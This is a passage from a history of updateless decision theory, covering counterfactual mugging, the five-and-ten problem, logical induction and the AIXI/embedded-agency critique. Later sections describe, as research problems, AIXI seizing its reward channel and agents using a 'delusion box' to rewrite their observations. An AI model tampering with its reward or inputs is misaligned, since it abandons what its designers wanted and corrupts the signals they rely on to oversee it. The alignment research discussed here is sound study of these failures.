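In step 3, the agent never rules out worlds that contradict her observations. In many problems this makes no difference to what she does. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent watches someone draw them one at a time without replacement, and before each draw she states a probability that the next ball will be red. Her score is higher the more probability she gave to the color that comes up. Someone who updates starts at 1/2 and drops to 4/9 after seeing one red ball. A UDT agent instead looks for the rule for turning past draws into predictions that has the best average score over all possible orders of the balls. Her prediction after one red ball affects her score only in the orders that begin with red. In those orders the second ball is red 4/9 of the time, so she also predicts 4/9.

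The two methods give different answers when an output has effects in worlds where the agent never receives that input. Counterfactual mugging, where TDT refuses to pay, is such a case. Vladimir Nesov introduced it in March 2009, as Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* records, and Dai wrote it out as a short program. (The agent pays on heads in his version, and not on tails.) Her balance starts at $100. If the coin lands heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and deducts $100 if S returns "give $100". If the coin lands tails, the program calls a predictor that examines S and works out what it would have returned on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the answer is "give $100". With an accurate predictor, the final balances are:

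| Output of S on "heads" | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent who updates on seeing heads will compare only the two entries in the heads column, and refuse to pay. A UDT agent compares the averages and pays. Paying costs $100 in half the cases, and in the other half it raises the chance of getting $10,000. For paying to be worthwhile, the predictor only has to be more than one percentage point likelier to forecast payment from an agent who pays than from one who refuses.

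Many people find this hard to accept, because an agent who has seen heads hands over her money and gets nothing in the only world she has any evidence of. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a LessWrong post of 2010, defends the theory by telling the reader to think "You're all your copies at once", including the copy in the tails world, until she learns which one she is. This doesn't quite cover the mugging, where she has learned how the coin landed and should still pay according to the theory. The recommendation comes from the goal Dai gave the agent, which weights the heads and tails runs at one half each, whatever she sees. An agent who cares only about the branch she is in has different preferences, which Dai's utility function cannot express because it ranges over histories of programs and has no term for "the one I am in".

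### Optimizing over policies

The rule in step 4 picks an output for the input the agent actually received. Dai had assumed that if every copy chose its own best output this way, the copies would together carry out the best overall plan. In February 2010 he reported a counterexample.

Suppose an experimenter copies the agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating, and each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Copy 1 considers returning A and must predict what copy 2 would then return. If it concludes that copy 2 would also return A, then by symmetry copy 2 would return B if copy 1 did, so both options look worthless and the copies get nothing. If it concludes that copy 2 would return the opposite letter, both options look equally good, so it may as well return A. But copy 2 reasons the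 same way and also returns A, so the copies again get nothing.

A designer could avoid this by building in a mathematical intuition that already links number 1 with A and number 2 with B. The agent would then do well, but only because the designer had solved the problem for it.

Dai's repair, called UDT1.1 to distinguish it from the original UDT1, makes the agent put its input aside at first. It considers every possible policy f and asks how the world-programs would run if S implemented it. In McAllister's notation, M now depends on the whole policy:

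$$f^{*} = \arg\max_{f} \sum_{E} M(f, E)\,U(E), \qquad Y^{*} = f^{*}(X)$$

The example has four policies. Two give the same letter to both numbers and earn nothing. The other two give different letters and earn $10 for each copy. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie between these two the same way, and then each looks up its own number. McAllister points out that the search for f* doesn't use X. The agent could finish it before observing anything, and would never have to calculate an expected utility again.

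The search takes a lot of computation, since with two possible outputs and 100 possible inputs there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10³⁰. Dai also claimed success only for agents with the same source code and the same preferences. UDT1.1 does not help agents with different code, which may break ties differently or list the options in different orders. Whether an agent should optimize single outputs or whole policies was still an open question in 2024, when *UDT1.01* returned to it.

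Dai had already used the idea of a complete plan in the comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, while discussing a case where cooperation seemed doubtful. Two people each design an AI to play a single prisoner's dilemma against the other's, and neither AI can read the other's code. Dai thought each designer would want their AI to defect, and he wanted a rule that produced this without a special exception. He suggested that the AI should imagine that its creator had written a table of the best output for every possible input, and return the entry for the input it had received. Such an AI pays in counterfactual mugging if its creator would have wanted that when writing the code. It defects against the other AI if the two designers' choices are independent, as Dai assumed. Yudkowsky disagreed with that assumption, replying that if Dai expected both designers to reach the same conclusion,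 he was already treating their choices as logically connected. Dai countered with a designer whose brain lesion makes him defect without harming his skill at building AIs, and who would then beat everyone else. Neither had a way to calculate how strongly the choices of two similar reasoners are connected, and the policy version of UDT doesn't provide one.

### Was AIXI among the motives?

In June 2012 Dai published *List of Problems That Motivated UDT*, which has ten entries. Sleeping Beauty comes first, several other entries also concern copies or many universes, and Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma come last. The third entry is "wireheading/Cartesianism", which Dai explains as the problem of formulating something like AIXI that cares about an external world and not just its sensory inputs. AIXI maximizes a number that arrives through an input channel, so it has as much reason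 to wirehead (seize control of the channel) as to do what the reward was meant to encourage.

Two more entries come from the same field. One is the problem of how something like Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove the change is worthwhile, could make sensible decisions that depend on an unproved mathematical statement. The other is how to avoid AIXI's assumption that the universe is computable.

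The list appears to contradict the idea that UDT arose independently of the critique of AIXI. Dai said that he included only problems that helped motivate UDT1 and left out any that came up after the 2009 post. But he wrote the list almost three years after that post, because he had noticed that he kept telling people in comments that UDT was a step towards solving their problems. He could easily have mistaken a problem that UDT turned out to help with for one that had led him to it.

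Dai's other recollections point to anthropic reasoning as the motivation. In the comments under the list, he says that his interest was mostly philosophical, and that in 1997 he had "no interest in AI at all" and was wondering how people would handle probabilities once minds could be copied. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) calls anthropic reasoning his "original reason" for thinking in an updateless direction. The mailing-list archives support these recollections. Dai asked his question about copying three years before Hutter introduced AIXI, so it can't have been a reaction to AIXI.

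The day after Dai described his oracle in February 2001, Schmidhuber, who worked at the same Swiss institute as Hutter, replied that it reminded him of Hutter's excellent recent work and linked to the AIXI paper. Dai later answered Mallah in that thread but not Schmidhuber, though he criticized the foundations of universal induction several times before 2009. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagines aliens selling black boxes that solve the halting problem, which no computer program can do. People who tested such a box for years might come to trust it, but an agent that considers only computable universes could never believe that it works.

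Dai returned to the subject in May and June 2009, in an exchange with Yudkowsky and with Abram Demski, later a co-author of "Embedded Agency". In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Dai (2009) argues that no definable probability distribution can give every simply described object a reasonable probability. For any proposed distribution, there is a first object whose probability falls below some tiny but easily written number. Those words are a short description of the object, yet the distribution gives it almost no probability. Yudkowsky answered that Solomonoff's distribution doesn't have to describe the universe correctly, because its purpose is to predict about as well as any computable rival. During the exchange Dai quoted a paper by Hutter on prediction errors, so he was reading Hutter two months before he posted UDT.

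These posts support the entry about uncomputable universes but not the one about Cartesianism. Their criticism is that Solomonoff's hypotheses are too narrow, and an agent could have broader hypotheses and still not be part of any universe they describe. The 2009 post that introduced UDT doesn't mention AIXI.

UDT nevertheless has the features that the Cartesianism entry calls for. Dai's world-program contains S and runs it, so it doesn't take the agent's actions as input the way AIXI's environment programs do. His utility function also applies to the history of the world, so a UDT agent gains nothing by tampering with its own senses unless the designer happened to value that. Dai had both features in place by 2006. The 2001 oracle already looked for itself inside simulated worlds and judged its answers by what happened there, because Dai wanted to reason about copies spread over many universes.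 Meeker's accusation of dualism was aimed at Dai's own proposal, not Hutter's. Some boundary does remain, since X reaches S as a tidy string of bits, and participants in a 2014 discussion under the post *Solomonoff Cartesianism* disagreed about whether this matters.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) therefore began independently of the critique of AIXI, and although its design answers part of that critique, it came out of anthropic puzzles. Dai knew some of Hutter's work by the time he wrote the theory up, and he may well have seen AIXI's Cartesianism as a further reason to want it. The evidence that he did is retrospective and includes the 2012 list and a remark, made in a LessWrong discussion several years after the 2009 post, that UDT was designed to move away from AIXI's kind of dualism.

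## 2010 to 2016: Attempts to define logical counterfactuals by proof and by probability

Dai had left UDT's "mathematical intuition" unspecified, and TDT depended on a hand-drawn graph. Between 2010 and 2016, researchers on LessWrong and at MIRI tried to define what would follow if an agent's code returned a given output. They began with formal proofs, which sometimes gave absurd answers, and then tried probabilities.

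### An agent that searches for proofs

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, described a toy version of UDT in which the agent has no uncertainty about how its world works. The world is a program that takes no input, calls the agent's program somewhere inside itself, and returns a number, the utility. The agent can read the source code of both programs. Newcomb's problem then looks like this, with 1 for taking one box and 2 for taking both:

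```
world():
    opaque = 1000000 if agent() == 1, otherwise 0
    extra  = 1000 if agent() == 2, otherwise 0
    return opaque + extra
```

The first call to the agent is the prediction and the second is the choice. The agent searches through formal proofs, up to some maximum length, for statements of the form

$$\text{agent}() = a \;\rightarrow\; \text{world}() = u$$

and then returns the action a that goes with the largest u it has found. In this example it easily proves that returning 1 implies $1,000,000 and that returning 2 implies $1,000. It doesn't even need to look at its own code to do so. It takes one box.

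The arrow is the "if … then" of formal logic, which makes a statement true whenever the part before the arrow is false. The agent returns 1, so "agent() = 2 → world() = 1000" is true, but it would also be true with any other number in place of 1000. Slepnev argued that this does no harm. Suppose the agent could prove that it won't return 2. It could then prove that returning 2 yields a billion dollars, and since it picks the option with the largest number, it would return 2, making what it had first proved false. This can't happen if the agent's axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only truths, so the agent never proves that all but one of the options it is comparing are impossible.

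In *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), Vladimir Nesov asked how an agent can control a program that takes no input, since the program's code already determines its output. He answered that the agent usually can't work out that output in advance, but it can make certain statements about its own decision true by deciding, and so it also controls whatever follows from those statements. A predictor's code might look nothing like the agent's and still always return the same answer, in which case the agent has to discover the connection by proof.

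Nesov warned against writing the world as a program that receives the agent's action as an input, because that form draws attention to one place where the decision matters and away from others, such as the prediction. He recommended inserting the agent's code into the world program and then ignoring where it was inserted. AIXI's environment programs have the form he warned against, but he was thinking of predictors and didn't mention AIXI.

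### The five-and-ten problem

The limit on proof length was a weak point because, as Slepnev conceded in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), it is an arbitrary constant that can't be derived from the world program. An agent without a limit needs another rule for when to stop searching for proofs, and the obvious one is to stop once it has proved an implication for each action. Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that proofs could then mislead the agent.

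Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works through the standard example, which became known as the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take $5 or $10, and gets whatever it takes:

```
universe():
    if agent() == 5:  return 5
    if agent() == 10: return 10

agent():
    for each action a (5, then 10):
        try the possible payoffs u in a fixed order
        stop at the first u for which there is a proof of
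            "agent() = a → universe() = u"
        record u as the value of a
    return the action with the higher recorded value
```

The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to prove facts about programs. The agent also has a halting oracle, an imaginary device for determining whether any given statement has a proof. Suppose the first payoff the agent tries is 5 for taking $5 and 0 for taking $10, and that PA can prove this from the agent's code.

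The trouble comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Write □S for "PA proves S". One might expect PA to prove □S → S for every statement S, since this only says that PA can be trusted about S. Löb showed that PA can prove this only about statements that it can prove anyway:

$$\text{If PA proves } (\Box S \rightarrow S), \text{ then PA proves } S.$$

Let S be the statement "agent() = 5". The argument then runs as follows:

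1. PA proves "agent() = 5 → universe() = 5" from the code of the universe, so the agent records a value of 5 for taking $5.
2. Suppose that PA proves S.
3. PA then also proves that the agent does not return 10.
4. Anything follows from a premise that PA can refute, so PA proves "agent() = 10 → universe() = 0".
5. The agent tries the payoff 0 first, learns that this implication has a proof, and records a value of 0 for taking $10.
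6. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent returns 5, which makes S true.

Steps 2 to 6 establish that if PA proves S, then S is true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □S → S. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves S. The proof supposed in step 2, that taking $10 yields $0, therefore exists, and the agent takes $5.

Every step in this argument is valid, and every statement PA proves along the way is true. "If the agent takes $10, it gets $0" is true in the logician's sense because the agent doesn't take $10. PA also proves that taking $10 yields $10, but the agent stops searching before it finds that proof. Researchers call the misleading implication a spurious counterfactual. It doesn't reflect what an agent would get by taking $10, and it is true only because the agent acts on it.

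More computing power would not help, because the agent already has an oracle more powerful than any computer. Rechecking the proof would not help either, because it contains no error. Better self-knowledge makes the problem worse, since step 5 depends on PA being able to prove the order of the search. If the agent had tried 10 first as the payoff for taking $10, it would have taken the $10.

An agent with limited time also cannot rely on finding the genuine proof first. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, considers an agent that receives a proof from a helper program and acts on it if it is valid. He uses Löb's theorem to construct a helper whose valid proof makes the agent choose a payoff of 5 over 10. He then adds a long calculation to the part of the universe program that pays 10. A genuine proof that this option pays 10 has to work through the calculation,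 but the spurious proof can skip it. An agent that begins with whichever action seems likely to have the shorter proof could therefore go wrong even without a malicious helper. If the long calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead, the same agent might choose correctly for a spurious reason, and someone testing it would not notice the problem.

### Doing what one has proved one will not do

Nesov found a fix, which Slepnev published in 2011. Before searching for implications, the agent checks whether its axioms prove that it will not take some action. If they do, it immediately takes that action. Slepnev called this "playing chicken with the universe".

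In the five-and-ten problem, suppose PA proved that the agent does not take the $10. The new rule would then make the agent take it, and PA would have proved a falsehood. PA is sound, so it has no such proof, and the agent can't use one to derive a spurious implication. The only payoff that PA can prove for taking the $10 is the real one. The agent records payoffs of 5 and 10 and takes the $10. It never uses the new rule, but if the rule were not in its code, the spurious proof would exist.

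By design, the rule turns the agent into the contrary AI that Dai imagined in 2006, which predicts its own decision and then does the opposite.

Slepnev valued the result because it gave a clear meaning to "optimal" in a world where only one action is possible. If the agent's axioms prove that some action is best, the agent returns that action. But the agent can't verify this about itself, because the argument assumes that the axioms are sound, and no consistent set of axioms of this kind can prove its own soundness.

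Benson-Tilsen asked whether a less drastic repair would work. He considered agents that differ only in the order in which they try payoffs, and proved that only orders that start with the highest possible payoff for every action guarantee the best action, whatever the real payoffs are. This works like Nesov's rule. If PA proved that the agent won't take some action, it would also prove that the action has the highest possible payoff, so the agent would take an action that PA had ruled out. These simple agents therefore need something like playing chicken to guarantee the best action.

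He was unhappy with this conclusion because such an agent sabotages its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule, and the rule is hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. The natural version is to take any action that has probability zero, but in the framework Benson-Tilsen considered, this might only raise the probability from zero to an infinitesimal.

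The rule also blocks only one way of proving a misleading implication. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that gets 5 for action 2. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that doing so yields 10. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then PA has proved that action 1 yields 10. PA could also prove that the agent takes action 1, and hence that PA is consistent. Gödel showed that if PA proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent, so the payoff is 0. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 0.

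PA is consistent, as practically every mathematician believes, so the payoff for action 1 is 10, but the agent gets only 5. PA never proves that the agent won't take action 1, because that would amount to proving its own consistency, so Nesov's rule is never triggered. The example was meant to challenge a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant, later a co-author of "Embedded Agency", that proof lengths could separate real consequences from spurious ones. Roughly, an implication would count as real if its proof was much shorter than any proof that its premise was false. A later problem called Troll Bridge has the same structure.

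None of these difficulties depends on AIXI. The agent in the five-and-ten problem knows the whole universe, has nothing to learn and receives no reward signal to tamper with. The problem arises because the agent can work out facts about its own output, as Emmy can in "Embedded Agency". AIXI doesn't face this problem because none of its environment programs contains AIXI. Repairing AIXI by putting the agent into its own model of the world would therefore expose it to the five-and-ten problem.

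### When the agent can simulate its predictor

Drescher described another case in which extra computing power hurts the agent. In "agent simulates predictor", the predictor in Newcomb's problem has less computing power than the agent. She can't run the agent's program to the end, but she can reason about it. The agent can run her program, so it knows what is in the opaque box before it chooses. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent takes both. The predictor can foresee this without knowing the details of the agent's calculation, so she leaves the opaque box empty. A weaker agent that couldn't compute her prediction might have received $1,000,000.

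*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) gives two formal versions of Newcomb's problem. They use PA and ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which are stronger than PA and can prove that it is sound. In both, the predictor fills the box if she finds a proof that the agent takes one box. The agent tries payoffs from the highest down and takes the first action it can prove leads to the payoff it is trying.

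| Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent's choice | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proofs in PA | Proofs in ZFC up to a length limit | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Proofs in ZFC up to a length limit | All proofs in PA | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first row, the agent's search is finite, so a proof in PA can follow it step by step to its result. ZFC proves that such a proof exists and that whatever PA proves is true. The agent therefore proves that the box is full exactly when it takes one box. It can't prove that any action leads to $1,001,000, but it can prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, so it takes one box.

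In the second row, only the predictor's search is finite, and the agent traces it. If the predictor filled the box, PA proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, the first payoff the agent tries. If she left it empty, PA proves that taking both leads to $1,000. There is a short proof in ZFC that the agent takes both boxes either way, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

A commenter pointed out that PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so this agent has no proof that its predictor reasons reliably and perhaps should take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves that taking one box leads to $0 and does not prove that it leads to $1,000,000.

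Another objection is that the problem is unfair. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* (2019) argues that the agent's algorithm matters here as well as its decision, because the predictor can only predict agents whose algorithms are simple enough. The problem would then fall outside the "decision-determined" class for which Yudkowsky claimed success. One can reply that a predictor who had watched many such games would learn what the agent does without understanding its code. She would then respond only to its behaviour, and the agent would still do better if she could predict that it would one-box.

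The same thing can happen in bargaining. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a game from Soares and Fallenstein, who took it from Slepnev. A human and an agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. A human who expects the agent to simulate her and make the best reply can write 9. The agent discovers this and writes 1. UDT doesn't update on observations, but that doesn't obviously help here, because the agent learned the human's number by calculating it rather than observing it.

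### Graphs and proofs compared

Logical counterfactuals are what philosophers call counterpossibles, statements about what would follow if something impossible were true. Many philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, hold that all such statements are trivially true. Yet mathematicians seem to reason with them, as when computability theorists ask what else we could compute if we could solve a problem that no program can solve.

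*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, compares the two methods this work had produced for making such statements precise. One uses a graph like Yudkowsky's, with a node for the output of the agent's algorithm, and the other uses a proof search like Slepnev's.

To draw the graph, someone has to recognize which physical processes carry out the agent's algorithm, even if an opponent runs it in another programming language or in deliberately obscured code. The graph also has to represent inexact copies. If the opponent in a prisoner's dilemma does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, the opponent's node should depend on both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness. Nobody had a procedure for deriving this from a description of the world. Even with the right nodes, the agent needs a rule for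 how changing one algorithm's output affects the others. Soares and Fallenstein ask about other agents that base their decisions on a rough model of the agent. Their outputs are clearly related to the agent's, but the theory doesn't specify how.

Proof search doesn't require anyone to draw the graph, because a proof about the world program traces the effects of the agent's output wherever they occur. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, for example, the search finds that cooperating leads to mutual cooperation without anyone pointing out the twin. Soares and Fallenstein try the best outcome first for every action, the order Benson-Tilsen showed to be safe. They accept that the search needs a halting oracle because they want to define the best action, not write a practical program. But the search finds nothing useful when the outcome is partly random or the axioms are too weak to prove what each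 action leads to.

Their more serious objection is that the definition fails when used to evaluate another algorithm's options. Suppose a program always outputs "low", in a world where "high" yields 3, "medium" yields 2 and "low" yields 1. We use the proof search to find the program's best option. The search starts with the best outcome, 3, and might consider "medium" before "high". PA easily proves that the program doesn't output "medium", so it also proves that if the program outputs "medium", the outcome is 3. The search therefore recommends "medium". The agent avoids this problem with its own decisions only because its code makes them hard to predict from its own axioms. A general account of what an algorithm could have done should not depend on that difficulty.

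The graph gives sensible answers, but a person must first supply the right dependencies. Proof search finds many of these by itself but treats every consequence of a false premise as equally valid. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a theory of counterpossibles would have to specify which laws of logic fail when a program returns an impossible output, and what else changes as a result. They are not sure the question has a meaningful answer.

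### Logical induction

Soares and Fallenstein hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would help define logical counterfactuals. An agent that hadn't finished calculating its own output could assign a probability to each of its possible actions and condition on each one without reasoning from impossible premises.

An early comment under Slepnev's 2010 post had shown that accurate probabilities for logical statements are not enough for an agent to choose well. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. A faulty probability module gives 99% to "action 1 implies a payoff of 1" and 99% to "action 2 implies a payoff of 5", so the agent takes action 2. Both statements are then true, the first because its premise is false, and the module would score well on accuracy.

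In 2016 Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Soares and two other colleagues at MIRI published *Logical Induction*, the most successful theory of logical uncertainty to come out of this work. They treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price on a given day is the probability the algorithm assigns to the statement that day. As trading goes on, a theorem prover slowly works through the consequences of the axioms. The prices form a logical inductor if no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this condition but is far too slow to use.

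This condition implies that the inductor's probability for each statement settles down over time, and that the final probabilities obey the laws of probability. Every provable statement ends up at 1 and every refutable one at 0. The inductor also learns patterns long before the theorem prover catches up. If a fast program generates an endless list of theorems, the inductor's probability for the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, even if the proofs are much too long for anyone to have found by then. If the distant digits of π look random to every fast method, the inductor learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. It also learns to estimate its own current probabilities accurately, without the paradoxes that usually accompany self-reference.

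An agent could use a logical inductor as Dai's mathematical intuition. To evaluate taking $10, it would compute the expected payoff given that it does so:

$$E[U \mid A = 10] = \frac{\sum_u u\,P(U = u,\ A = 10)}{P(A = 10)}$$

But suppose the agent is almost certain that it will take the $5. It gives a probability of 0.00009 to taking $10 and getting nothing, and 0.00001 to taking $10 and getting $10. Its probability for the theorem "if I take $10, I get $10" is then 0.99991. Yet given that it takes $10, it has a 90% chance of getting nothing, so its expected payoff is only $1 and it takes the $5, as it expected to.

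The logical inductor's guarantees don't rule this out. They force the probability of taking $10 and getting nothing towards zero, but the probability of taking $10 may shrink just as fast, which leaves the ratio between them unconstrained. A trader who knows that taking $10 yields $10 could bet on that payoff, with the bet called off if the agent takes $5. If the agent always takes $5, the trader never collects. "Embedded Agency" later discussed making the agent try actions at random, so that such bets are sometimes settled.

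An agent can choose badly even when its conditional probabilities are correct. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an agent that takes the best action only if cosmic rays have hit its hardware, in which case it would pay a good deal to have itself reset. If the choice is between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and a reset costs $8, the agent correctly expects to be left with $2 if it takes the $10, because it does so only on the rare occasions when it is damaged. It therefore prefers the $5. But an undamaged agent that took the $10 would not need a reset and would keep all of it.

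## 2012 to March 2014: The AIXI critique and the dispute over whether updateless decision theory had answered it

The agents in the proof-search work know the complete source code of their world from the start. Critics of AIXI asked how an agent could learn about a world that contains the agent itself, and their papers and posts had little to do with predictors or copies. MIRI followed both lines of work, and in March 2014 people from each argued in public about whether UDT had already solved the critics' problem.

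### An agent that its environment runs

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who worked in Hutter's field, worried that an agent would take foolish risks if it didn't recognize that something outside it could alter its memory or its computer. Their paper *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) builds up, in stages, a definition of intelligence for an agent that runs inside its environment.

Orseau and Ring start from AIXI, which has unlimited computing power. A real machine that followed its formula would calculate forever and never act. They therefore borrow an idea from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and look for the best program that a given machine can run within its limits on time and memory. They then move the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes the program it wants to run next, and the environment delivers the one it will actually run. The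 two can differ, because the environment includes engineers who update the code and accidents that damage it. At this stage an ideal computer outside the environment still performs the agent's computations. In the last stage the environment performs them, just as the physical world runs a laptop.

Let πₜ be the agent's whole state at step t, meaning its code and memory together. Apart from a limit on the length of the initial program π₁, the definition is

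$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi_1} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{1:t}) = \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi_{1:t})\,\big[\gamma_{t+1}\,u(\pi_{1:t+1}) + V(\pi_{1:t+1})\big]$$

Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces a particular next state given the history so far, u is the utility of a history, and γ is a discount that keeps the total finite.

AIXI's formula maximizes over actions in every cycle. Orseau and Ring's formula maximizes only over the initial program, then averages over what the environment might do to it. They accept that real choice then belongs to the people who write that program. They add that those people are also part of the environment, so the agent is ultimately a product of the environment's initial conditions. Treating the programmers the same way would leave nothing to maximize over and put them in Emmy's position.

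Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent begins as a small square of cells, part of which is its "heart". The agent's utility is 1 while the heart keeps its pattern and 0 otherwise. Gliders, patterns that travel across the grid, can enter from outside and destroy the heart. The best agent is the initial square whose heart survives longest on average, and it may have to learn about gliders and avoid them. The agent can drift away from its original cells, and nothing on the grid marks where it stops and the world begins.

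When the environment contains the agent's code, no reinforcement learner can eventually do as well as every other agent in all environments, because for any agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Yudkowsky's restriction of TDT to "decision-determined" problems excludes such cases.

When an embedded agent calculates the consequences of its actions, the calculation itself affects the world, so the agent has to reason about itself. Orseau and Ring avoid this difficulty by scoring every program from the outside and taking the best one, whether or not it reasons about itself. They admit that they know very little about ρ. Bill Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the framework has no formula for computing ρ, because it makes no assumption about how the agent observes its environment. Orseau and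 Ring's definition is a standard for judging embedded agents, but an agent inside the world could not use it to learn about that world or to compare its own options.

MIRI knew of this work. In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser brought up an earlier paper in which Ring and Orseau had shown that some advanced agents would take control of their own inputs. The pair had imagined giving four kinds of agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Every agent except the one whose goal was knowledge would use the box constantly.

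### The anvil problem

Rob Bensinger developed the critique in a series of LessWrong posts. *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger 2014) describes AIXI's framework as two machines, Alice the agent and Everett the environment. Whatever one machine writes on its output tape appears on the other's input tape, and they can't affect each other in any other way. A real environment can also affect an agent without going through its sensors, for example by erasing its memory or dropping it into a volcano.

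Bensinger's main example is what Yudkowsky called the anvil problem. If someone built AIXI and rewarded it for scientific discoveries, it might drop an anvil on its own head as an experiment. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that prints observations and rewards in response to actions. AIXI can therefore predict what it would observe after the anvil lands, but according to Bensinger it can't represent the possibility that nobody will be left to observe anything.

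An obvious repair is to include programs that halt. Bensinger replies that AIXI would give them too little weight. Suppose an instruction to halt when the anvil lands adds 20 bits to a program. The longer program would have about a millionth of the weight of the original, even though both have predicted AIXI's experience equally well so far. AIXI can't gather evidence for the halting program, because the anvil would destroy AIXI before it could observe any.

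A commenter noted a weak point in the argument. AIXI's standard collection already includes programs that stop printing and run forever in silence, so AIXI can consider an end to its experience. How much extra code is needed to predict that end also depends on the program. Another commenter suggested that AIXI would come to favour a program that simulates the physical world, finds the machine running AIXI and reads off its inputs. Such a program might not need a special instruction about anvils, because smashing the camera in the simulation would change what the program reads.

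Three AIXI researchers commented anonymously on Bensinger's drafts. One saw no real difference between death and an endless blank observation with the worst possible reward, which AIXI can certainly represent. The same researcher said that any learner, human or machine, might drop an anvil on itself before finding out that this is bad. Other commenters similarly said that trial and error is a poor way to learn when some mistakes are permanent. The agent then needs to know something about the danger in advance, whether or not it can represent itself. A commenter who had discussed the problem with Hutter said his view was roughly that AIXI would watch its own body through its camera and model its hardware well enough that the anvil would not matter in practice.

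Bensinger answered that no living person has experienced death, yet people avoid it in situations their ancestors never faced. They see others die and conclude that they would die too, because they believe they are the same kind of thing as the people who died. AIXI can study other computers and learn that anvils destroy them, but none of its hypotheses describes a computer that runs AIXI.

These replies weaken the anvil example as a prediction of AIXI's behavior, since AIXI might well leave anvils alone after enough experience of broken cameras and lost robot arms. But the replies do not remove the gap in its hypotheses. A program that simulates the world and reads a camera explains where AIXI's observations come from, but it still takes AIXI's actions as free inputs. If the simulated anvil crushes the simulated computer, the actions keep arriving from outside. One of the anonymous researchers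 described how AIXI would interpret a fault in its hardware. Suppose that from step 718 onwards, the command to stretch out the left arm moves the right arm instead. AIXI can learn this change, and will believe that it issued the usual command and that the world responded differently. That explanation is good enough for a crossed wire, but not for damage to the part of the machine that chooses the command, because AIXI's formula assumes that its future choices will always follow the same rule.

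### Rewards and self-improvement

Bensinger names two other symptoms. The first is AIXI's tendency to take over its reward channel, which Dai had listed in 2012. If AIXI learns enough about its hardware, it will find that the state of its reward circuit predicts its reward better than whether it does what its programmers wanted. It can then get more reward by tampering with the circuit than by doing its job. Bensinger grants that this is not a mistake by AIXI's own standard, because AIXI aims only to maximize reward.

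This symptom concerns what the agent values, and Bensinger acknowledges that it and dualism don't always occur together. Alex Mennen had proposed a variant of AIXI with preferences about what happens inside the environment program. Such an agent would have less reason to tamper with its input, but it is still Cartesian. It could care about paperclips in the world without having any hypothesis in which it is made of the same material as the paperclips.

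The other symptom is that AIXI would not improve itself. Even if it came to understand the computer attached to its camera in great detail, it would not recognize that a faster processor would make it think faster. *The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue between Bensinger, who presents his own and Yudkowsky's views, and a fictional defender of AIXI, who proposes to teach it such things by reward and punishment. For example, the trainer might punish AIXI a little more with each step it takes towards a cliff. Bensinger answers that AIXI would notice the trainer's hands moving to the punishment button and conclude that the cliff is only a problem while the hands are there, without learning anything about falling.

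One of the anonymous researchers thought the arguments posed no problem for AIXI until it was far more intelligent than humans. But Bensinger was concerned with AIXI as an ideal for others to approximate. A system designed to approximate the wrong ideal may inherit its blind spots, even if its computer is much too small to run the ideal itself.

### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger called the remaining work naturalized induction, the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner as a physical part. *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, the first post in his series, starts with an example. An agent named Cai sees a sequence of colors, all cyan, magenta or yellow, and has to predict the next one. Cai might suppose that it is a tile in a grid that changes by fixed rules. To test this idea, it needs a claim about how the grid produces the colors it sees, such as "I see cyan when the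 tile on my left is black." Bensinger calls such a claim a bridge hypothesis. It links physical states of the world to the agent's own sensations and computations.

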